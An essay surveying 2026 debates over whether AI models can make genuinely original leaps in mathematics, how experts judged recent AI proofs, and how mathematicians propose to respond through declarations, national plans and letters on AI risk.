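He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's classification of inference, which Peirce illustrated with beans. In deduction, we know that all the beans in a bag are white and that these beans are from the bag, so we can be certain that these beans are white. In induction, we see that many beans from the bag are white and infer that all of them are. In abduction, we know that the bag contains only white beans, find some white beans on the table, and guess that they came from the bag. The guess is a hypothesis that would explain the facts. It could be wrong, but it introduces something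 that neither the rule nor the observation contained.

Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. Conversely, if a physicist in a closed box accelerating steadily through empty space let go of several objects, the floor would catch up with them all at the same time. They would seem to fall together whatever they weighed, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

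Zahavy argues that induction could not have led Einstein to general relativity. Newton's theory fitted the data extremely well, and experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. It might well have accounted for the drift by adding a planet rather than by revising the theory of space and time.

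Deduction could not have produced the principle either, because the principle is one of the premises. Zahavy does think a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly thought the equations did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

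That leaves abduction. Einstein's abduction relied on imagining a bodily sensation, and language models have only text, so Zahavy concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of the jump. As a remedy, he proposes world models, which are simulated environments with consistent physics where an AI can act. The AI could cut an elevator's cable and observe what happens instead of reading about it.

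The case against induction is convincing for this one discovery. But Einstein's use of a bodily sensation does not show that everyone needs one. Zahavy's other examples are Kepler's belief that the Sun had to be at the centre and the anger that drove Marx, and a physics simulator would supply neither.

The argument also fits mathematics poorly, as Zahavy partly acknowledges. He tailored his proposal to the physical sciences and writes that in mathematics the simulation would have to take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems". AI agents can already explore that landscape by computing examples and testing arguments in Lean. But he also points out that Einstein was not trying to prove a given theorem. AI's most famous results in mathematics answer questions people had already stated precisely, so they don't refute him.

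### Jumps without a body

Several replies appeared in August. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe an objection by Zheng-Xin, who notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations without needing a falling observer. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a particle with certain properties carries gravity, and deduced most of the rest. But quantum field theory did not exist in 1907, so Feynman's derivation shows only that a jump can become unnecessary after other people have made different ones.

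Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate an infinite amount of energy, most of it at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy only in packets of size hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. High-frequency packets are then so large that the object rarely emits one, and the total is finite. He didn't have to imagine any physical sensation to come up with this. Balani and Panda think he did it because the consequences of keeping the old theory had become unbearable, and that a language model with fixed settings faces no such consequences for being wrong. They cite experiments in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal questions got harder, while the spread of their answers hardly changed.

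The history supports them less than they suggest. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that fit new measurements, and he then introduced the packets to explain why it worked. Data therefore played a larger part than they allow, and Planck was not mainly reacting to an infinity, which physicists named the "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911. Their experiments suggest that models are bad at detecting their own errors, but Lean reports errors to a model that works with it.

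Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that a body can help with abduction but denies that every case requires one. Farmer concentrates on "identity abduction", the guess that two structures from different fields are the same. To count, the guess must state exactly which part corresponds to which, must not have been supplied in the prompt, and must have a consequence that can be checked afterwards. In Farmer's one documented case, a model looked at a diagram from a theory about the lasting traces of gravitational waves. It proposed that the theory's central equations were equivalent to those astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this.

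One real case of a model noticing that two known structures are the same would refute the claim that no model can do this. Farmer does not treat one case as evidence that models are creative in general, and proposes a benchmark with blinded runs and misleading decoys to test whether they are. Even a perfect score would not settle Freedman's question of whether AI can have a new idea, because noticing that two known structures are the same is arguably a very good recombination of existing ideas.

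The most careful experiment is in Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato's *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026). They gave fourteen models incomplete structures to fill in, first without constraints and then with constraints that ruled out the obvious answer. In the simplest example, a hidden set has one known element, and the obvious guess is that it has no others. The constraints limit the set to at most three elements and require an operation that leaves the known element in place, moves at least one element, and puts everything back if performed twice. The only solution is to invent two new elements that the operation swaps.

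Of the 13,300 answers the models gave under constraints, only one was the obvious answer. On one family of problems, three of the models gave the right answer in 159 of 162 trials, although without the constraints they had chosen the obvious one in 106 of 108. So models can abandon a default answer and invent something to replace it. But Shi and colleagues told the models which constraints to satisfy and what form the answer should take, while Einstein had to work out both himself. The researchers say they have tested only one step of the jump.

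*Wiring the 'Why'*, an April 2026 survey, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models is still at an early stage. The survey came out a month before OpenAI's unit-distance result, so it is of little use for judging the models behind the October release.

### What experts found in the proofs

Nobody in this debate had looked closely at research mathematics, where experts can read a proof and say where its ideas came from. Quanta Magazine calls the unit-distance proof innovative because it uses ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Another OpenAI result from the summer concerned games in which two separated players share entangled quantum particles and answer a referee's questions. If the players cannot always win one game, their chance of winning many at once should shrink exponentially with the number of games. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker, polynomial rate.

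The AI proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that experts in two other fields probably knew "in some collective fashion". A month earlier, GPT-5.5 had not got very far on the same problem. Both results fit the "convex hull" that Freedman had in mind that summer. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, similarly said in August that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

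Opinions seem to differ more on the October proof about the zeros of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on its originality. The manuscript contains a new sieve (a standard type of counting tool in number theory), but it describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote Frank Calegari, who calls the theorem a very strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined" proving without the full Riemann hypothesis. Both opinions can be right, since the first is about the methods and Calegari's is about the result.

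This is also the result whose proof experts have studied most thoroughly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but that this one needed none. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who helped develop some of the techniques used in the proof, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford considered it AI's most significant achievement in mathematics up to then.

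The best-understood example from the release that made Freedman think of "more" is therefore a recombination, which counts against his impression that AI had gone beyond the hull. It also makes the hull look much richer than people had assumed, because experts had believed that this theorem could not be proved without a jump.

Mathematicians don't usually fault one another for recombining known ideas. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich says that comparable work by a human would mean "an instant Fields Medal". Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick appeared in two of OpenAI's solutions, told Proofs and Prompts that, according to common wisdom, each mathematician has only a few tricks and uses them again and again. He still called the two solutions "deeply creative".

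The Unique Games proof is a better candidate for a jump. Dana Moshkovitz, who struggled with the paper on the night of its release, told Aaronson that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" and described the construction as "alien craziness". Few people were better placed to recognize a familiar code, but this was her first impression, and the zeta-function proof shows that surprising results can have familiar parts. The catalogue *What the Machine Invented* explains that at least one important step in the Unique Games proof adjusts a test so that an existing theorem applies. People were also inventing codes at the time, as Dor Minzer and his students did for 4-to-1 games.

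Nobody seems to have judged the originality of the full Riemann proof yet, which exists only as code. It might contain a brilliant new concept or a very long chain of standard estimates. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge puts its length at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Mathematicians are curious about the proof, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk on 1 December that drew hundreds of them to a Cambridge lecture theatre.

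In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By that standard, they say, the AI proofs are not proofs. This is a reasonable objection to 60,000 pages of code, but not to the zeta-function result, which human experts have analyzed and learned from. The objection also doesn't settle whether AI had a new idea, since an idea can be original before anyone else understands it.

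### What would count as evidence

Freedman goes too far when he writes that there is "no evidence one way or the other" on whether the era of human insight into mathematics is ending. His own view moved from "closure" to "more" in about half a year because of what the models had done. He may be wrong about the last step, but the models clearly got better at combining distant ideas over that time, and they now do some of the work that used to require human insight.

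There is also some evidence on the other side. The zeta-function proof depends partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł pioneered, but this shows only that AI needed old human ideas. Alpöge's account is more relevant. He says he steered Claude towards the right framework for the Riemann hypothesis, which may mean that a model still needed a new human idea in November.

The lack of a clear AI jump is weak evidence that humans are superior. Freedman retells a story in which Einstein says a person is lucky to have one or two ideas in a lifetime. If jumps are that rare, most theorems by people don't contain one either. Freedman guesses that creativity is real and that people and machines both have "occasional access" to it.

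Researchers could test this by training a model only on mathematics from before some important idea. For example, they could use work from before Khovanov homology, the theory behind the lasagna modules, which dates from about 1999, and ask the model for better ways to tell knots apart. If it produced something equivalent to Khovanov homology, then either the model had made a jump or the idea had never required one. The researchers would have to avoid giving hints, which is hard when they know the answer, and they would have much less text to train on than companies use today.

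Experts could also judge proofs without knowing who wrote them. The proofs would need rewriting in a common style, because readers could otherwise recognize an AI paper by its prose. In an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, Daniel Litt said that the models had not yet solved problems that require creativity. But he warned that people who judge a problem's difficulty after seeing the solution tend to raise their standards when the solver is a machine. He also suggested that a new technique might be a combination of a hundred different things. Judges should therefore write down what would count as a new idea before reading the proofs.

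A slower test is whether other people find an AI's inventions useful. The new code from the Unique Games proof was probably just a device for one proof if nobody needs it again, but if mathematicians begin to use it on unrelated problems, it will have become a concept in its own right, as Khovanov homology did.

These tests concern AI's creativity, and people could still have valuable ideas even if machines had them too. To test whether human insight is becoming less important, one could give each new generation of models a set of open problems, with and without suggestions from mathematicians, and compare how many they solve. The problems would have to be hard enough that each generation still failed on many of them without help. If the suggestions helped less with each generation until they made no difference, that would be strong evidence that the era Freedman describes was ending, at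 least for solving problems people have already posed.

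## What other mathematicians say should be done

Whether or not AI has ideas of its own, mathematicians have to decide what they want from their subject. Freedman mostly assumes that good work brings the hardest open problems closer to a solution. Other mathematicians think the subject has a different purpose, so they give different advice. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) recorded a discussion of what people value in doing mathematics, held in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia.

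### Theorems as a stand-in for understanding

In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao (2026) explains why mathematics proved so vulnerable to AI. Anyone can check a proof objectively, producing one requires no laboratory, and models can learn from an enormous digital literature. AI companies therefore worked on mathematical problems before tasks that lack these advantages. Tao says mathematics is moving from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance".

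When proofs were scarce, whoever found one usually understood it, so counting theorems was a reasonable way to measure insight. That no longer works, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. It now has a proof that nobody has read in full, so the count of theorems has gone up with very little gain in human understanding. Tao calls problem-solving a proxy for more valuable goals and thinks that pursuing it blindly is now "actively harmful". Tao hopes for a "Math 2.0" in which AI helps sustain the mathematical community and the understanding that guides applications.

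This is a change of tone for Tao. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. On 11 September he and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration against the mass production of proofs. A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

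David Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, had argued something similar in April in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He says that the hard part of some of his best work was finding the right definitions, after which the proofs were easy. The old puzzle of the Königsberg bridges shows how this can happen. The city had seven bridges connecting four pieces of land, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler ignored the rest of the map and counted the bridges at each piece of land, which gives 5, 3, 3 and 3. Each time a walker passes through a piece of land, they use two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. Only the start and end of the walk can therefore have an odd number of bridges. All four do, so no such walk exists.

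Bessis became known for solving a classical problem about groups of symmetries. A main part of his solution was a definition from a preprint that he never submitted to a journal, and he considers the definition the better work. But he writes that mathematicians give definitions "zero points" and think even less of explanations. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) would give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had.

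Freedman's workspace would have suited Bessis well. Other mathematicians have cited Bessis's preprint dozens of times, so a record of its use would have shown its value. He also never wrote the hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries it needed, which is the kind of unfinished work Freedman would give to an AI. But Bessis also announced his favourite theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, without a written proof, and he thinks this removed any incentive for others to write it up. A library of half-finished ideas could remove that incentive for many more results unless it also credited the people who finished them.

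Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the medallists' declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who value understanding as a means to solving problems to those who value problems as a means to understanding. He does not want to tell a large part of the profession, including himself, that its temperament is wrong. He has no obvious reason to be lenient towards AI, because language models have removed one of the main motivations for his research group. The group was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and the models succeeded without its insights.

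Gowers's reply supports Freedman's case. Freedman's advice suits mathematicians who mainly solve problems, and they also have the most to lose because machines now do what they enjoy most.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, told Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians accept it. He expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people wrote the classification and somebody understood each part when it appeared. That isn't true of most of the Riemann proof.

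Freedman could fairly say that he never treats proofs as the goal. He wants people to find their own "lens" on a problem, and he worries about the end of "human insight into mathematical structure". Hard problems may be the best way to make people look for such insight. But if his score counted every use of an idea, even in proofs nobody reads, it would repeat the mistake Tao describes.

### Who decides what is worth proving

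Valuing understanding above theorems may not protect mathematicians for long if AI also becomes good at definitions and explanations. The computer scientist Amit Sahai thinks AI already does more than calculate quickly. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), he writes that the systems he has worked with produce "beautiful new ideas".

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman of Princeton (2026) says mathematicians should stop looking for something only people can do. He argues that a machine may help to find and evaluate questions but cannot decide what matters to people. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value mathematicians give them. When proofs become easy to produce, he thinks mathematicians should change what they reward, even if outsiders accuse them of moving the goalposts. He points out that nobody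 would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold the day someone invented a way to make it.

A profession that sets its own goals can always claim to have met them, and the taxpayers and students who support it may disagree. Braverman's first answer is that academic research mathematics in the United States employs only about 8,000 people, so it costs society little. The second is that a world in which machines do most of the thinking will need many people who can question their output, in government and industry as well as universities. This second answer is a strong argument for teaching mathematics widely, but a weaker one for paying people to study four-dimensional spheres, unless such research keeps the teachers good.

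Braverman's view conflicts with two of Freedman's proposals. Freedman judges whether a problem is hard enough by whether models can solve it, and he would let them report how useful people's ideas have been. Both proposals make AI the standard, while Braverman insists that humans are the reference point and "not a runner being chased". Freedman could reply that the models would only be counting how often other people found an idea useful. But someone would still have to decide which uses count, and on Braverman's view that should be the mathematical community.

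### The Leiden Declaration and dependence on companies

If mathematics belongs to everyone who contributes to it, the community also has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) tried to set such terms in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden with about 60 participants, and sixteen people wrote it over the following eight months. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports just over 130 signatories on the first day, and there were 4,445 by late November. The signatories include the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

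The declaration starts from five values. Proofs should give both certainty and understanding. Authors should take credit and responsibility for their results. Nobody should need secret knowledge or a company's equipment to follow an argument. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards. They should also choose the direction of research themselves.

Most of the recommendations follow from these. People who use AI should remain solely responsible for the correctness and citations of what they publish, and only people should receive credit. Nobody should train a model on mathematical work without consent. Results should still go through peer review, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. Governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing, and there should be research laboratories independent of industry. Mathematicians should also consider whether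 a small or non-proprietary system would be enough, even if using it delays the result.

That last recommendation is nearly the opposite of Freedman's, since he looks forward to AI speeding up communication tenfold. Other parts of his proposal are closer to what these mathematicians recommend. Members of his workspace would consent to training, and people would get the credit. He also calls the workspace a "parallel" publication process, which leaves room for journals.

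The disagreement over training is about what it produces. Alper and colleagues explain that companies like mathematics because a computer can check formal proofs without human help, so a model can attempt vast numbers of problems and learn from each result. The companies hope that this skill extends to reasoning in general, and they sell some of the resulting general-purpose models for uses that include war and mass surveillance. A topologist who contributes an idea about knots might therefore be helping to improve a model for purposes unrelated to topology, a possibility Freedman does not discuss.

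He also says little about what happens once mathematicians depend on the companies. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, is as impressed as Freedman by being able to question the entire mathematical literature in conversation. But he thinks the leading American companies want to privatize scientific inquiry and sell research by subscription. He contrasts this with public projects such as the Human Genome Project. A mathematician with years of ideas and a professional record stored in a company's system would find it hard to leave. Freedman could answer that he wants all the frontier models to share one workspace, so no single company would control it. This would help if one company withdrew, but not if they all raised their prices or lost interest in mathematics.

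A public laboratory like the one Alper and colleagues want would be a better safeguard. Judging by the estimates for the October release, running a model on a typical problem is affordable. But training a frontier model costs far more than most universities can afford, so the laboratory would need government funding or a company willing to license its model on fair terms.

The declaration has its own weaknesses. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, expects credit for human work to get diluted as AI proofs multiply, and cannot see how any of the recommendations would prevent it. Some of the text has aged quickly because it describes the technology as of May. The first threat it lists is convincing but false AI proofs. Lean has made these much less of a problem for the biggest results, although the declaration rightly adds that a formal statement can mistranslate the original. Its advice that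 governments consult mathematicians still seems current, but the accompanying "Don't believe the hype" looks dated after the autumn's results.

Nobody can force companies to follow the recommendations either. Calegari thinks mathematicians should concentrate on hiring, publishing and training students. He is right that they have far more control over these than over trillion-dollar companies. But OpenAI did adopt part of AGMAI's advice within a week, so Freedman's appeal to the companies is not hopeless.

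### Students and public trust in the Dutch plan

Mathematicians in the Netherlands have begun to turn these arguments into a national plan. Brune and van Erven (2026) published a draft, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, on 27 November for discussion at a workshop a week later. They accept Tao's account of proof abundance and build on the Leiden Declaration. Like Braverman, they hold that a result gets its value from its effect on people. They want mathematicians to choose which questions deserve limited resources and to give higher status to those who digest and explain results.

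Brune and van Erven also argue that high-stakes uses of mathematics need someone who understands the mathematics deeply and whom society can hold accountable. Mathematics makes things such as encryption and vaccine trials reliable, they say, but applying it involves choices that a proof can't settle. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unvaccinated people fall ill and only 8 of 1,000 vaccinated people do. If people fall ill independently of each other, a useless vaccine would do this well by luck only about 2% of the time. Lean could check that calculation, but not whether people really did fall ill independently. If half of the unvaccinated patients sang in the same choir and infected each other, the 2% would mean very little.

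This gives mathematicians a purpose that does not depend on proving theorems before AI does, and a good reason to care about how students learn. Freedman's essay has no equivalent because it is entirely about research. The Dutch plan encourages experiments with AI tutors but recommends that students keep regular contact with teachers and each other, citing the harm done by remote study during the Covid pandemic. It also calls for early-career mathematicians to have a real say in how the profession changes.

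Freedman writes that absorbing what AI knows will turn good teachers into great ones, but he does not explain how a student becomes a mathematician. A story Gowers tells about himself shows the difficulty. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two nth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another nth power when n is greater than 2. He started with cubes, and looked for a reason why two successive cubes never differ by a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have the differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that higher powers also lead to a constant if you keep taking differences, and that the constant is n! for nth powers.

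He did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Euler had settled the case of cubes two centuries earlier. But when his teachers reached this topic years later, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. If he had followed Freedman's advice and let an AI teach him everything about the problem first, he could have learned of Euler's proof within seconds and might never have played with the differences.

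Freedman could reply that he is addressing people who already spend their lives on open problems, and that he also wants them to "lie back and allow creativity to strike". Knowing the literature probably helps them more than it hurts, but students may need to work unaided for a few hours or days before they ask the machine.

### Loss and working without AI

For some mathematicians, the trouble with AI is personal. Sahai remembers fellow students who gave up research because the best in the class understood everything so much faster. He writes that all mathematicians will now find out how it feels to be unable to keep up. Christina Pagel, another mathematician, calls her 2026 essay, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, "an existential crisis of ...". Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, she counts how many famous problems were solved each year, and finds about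 three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

She finds the truth of the Riemann hypothesis almost the least interesting part of the news, because hardly anyone doubted it. She cares about the new links between branches of mathematics that the proof almost certainly contains. Nobody knows where they are, and she cites Levent Alpöge's estimate that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages, about four times the length reported elsewhere. Finding the links would be similar to the work people have already done to simplify other AI proofs, but on a larger scale. Freedman's advice to study hard suits this task well, although he would rather people think about unsolved problems.

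His other advice to the discouraged is to "fight back" or "bounce back", and Tristan Buckmaster is a good example. In November, two months after his dispute with OpenAI over Navier–Stokes, he and Alpöge posted a proof that a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Pagel points out that this result is stronger than OpenAI's. Few mathematicians have Buckmaster's expertise or a collaborator at Anthropic, so his example may not encourage everyone. Still, in *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) found the tone of mathematicians' responses generally positive, even though they all expected their working lives to change.

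Others would rather not use AI at all. Etingof and Gerovitch call them "AI-vegan mathematicians" and respect their choice. One good reason is that an AI cannot have the experience of solving a problem for you. Someone who wants to climb a mountain gains nothing from hearing that a helicopter has landed on the summit, and someone who wants to solve a problem may feel the same about a Lean certificate. The Leiden Declaration gives ethical reasons, since mathematicians may not want to support companies whose models are used for purposes they find abhorrent.

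Mathematicians who don't use the models may also be useful to everyone else. Braverman argues that a community can judge mathematics credibly only if plenty of its members actively do it. If all mathematicians did their work with the models, it would be very hard to tell which ideas still come from people, so Freedman's question about whether the era of human insight is ending might never be answered.

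Freedman writes, "Some mathematicians may choose to keep the AIs at arm's length", and his plan leaves them room to do so, since the workspace is only for volunteers and ordinary journals would continue. But he advises only those who use AI. Mathematicians who avoid it can't follow his instruction to let AI exhaust a problem first, and if they follow the rest and choose a central problem, someone with a model may solve it before they do. They can't fully keep their distance either, because companies can train on their published papers. The Leiden Declaration would let authors opt out of this.

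A university would also have to decide whether to pay for mathematics done without AI. It could do so to train people, or to keep people able to judge what machines produce. If enjoyment is the only reason to do it, mathematics may become more like chess, where only a few of the many people who love the game make a living from it.

### Mathematicians and the dangers of AI

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger AI might pose to humanity's existence. The number theorist Ben Green publicized the letter on Tao's blog, where Tao added that he supported it but was ineligible to sign because he had worked with AI companies. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians have a special duty to speak, because the public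 often wonders whether warnings about AI are just company hype, and mathematicians can see for themselves how fast it is improving.

This makes them expert witnesses, whatever they think of proofs and understanding. But mathematics may be an unusual case. Tao describes AI's abilities as extremely uneven, and the reasons he gives for its success in mathematics, such as objective checking, do not apply to most other work. Fast progress on theorems is therefore good evidence that the technology is powerful, but weaker evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

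Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating convened a Royal Society meeting on 29 October. More than 300 people came and over 750 watched online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Green told them a golden age was possible but "much of what we value is under threat". Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that the fellows had a conference in mind when they asked the president to declare an AI "emergency". Number 10's blog post about the meeting, *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), lists human understanding, publishing, recognition and research culture as topics. These are closer to the concerns of Tao and the Leiden group than to the danger that prompted the fellows' letter.

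In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post on LessWrong, an academic reports that leading mathematicians are taking jobs at AI companies without having thought for five minutes about whether AI could cause human extinction. The author wants someone to explain the basic arguments to them before they decide. In private conversations that relied on personal trust, the author has already persuaded about twenty acquaintances to put the risk above 5%, but has no good plan for reaching hundreds more.

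The author mainly wants to persuade people not to join AI companies, and recruiting them to make AI safer would be a bonus. In the comments, one mathematician offers a new collection of open problems on AI safety, in eight research agendas. Another commenter objects that many such problems are too vague or too hard to make progress on. A third suggests research on increasing human intelligence instead. The author also mentions Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year and then joined OpenAI to work on safety, so working at an AI company doesn't always mean ignoring the danger.

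Freedman's essay, published on the same website, does not mention the danger. He agrees with Green that the models are astonishing and will get stronger, but he concludes that mathematicians should help improve them. The workspace he proposes would use everything mathematicians type to "strengthen the AIs". He could argue that one person's contribution would be negligible because, as he predicts, the models will improve anyway "through routine maturation of the technology". But his proposal is for the whole profession, and if mathematicians' ideas made no difference to the models, the companies would have little reason to train on them.
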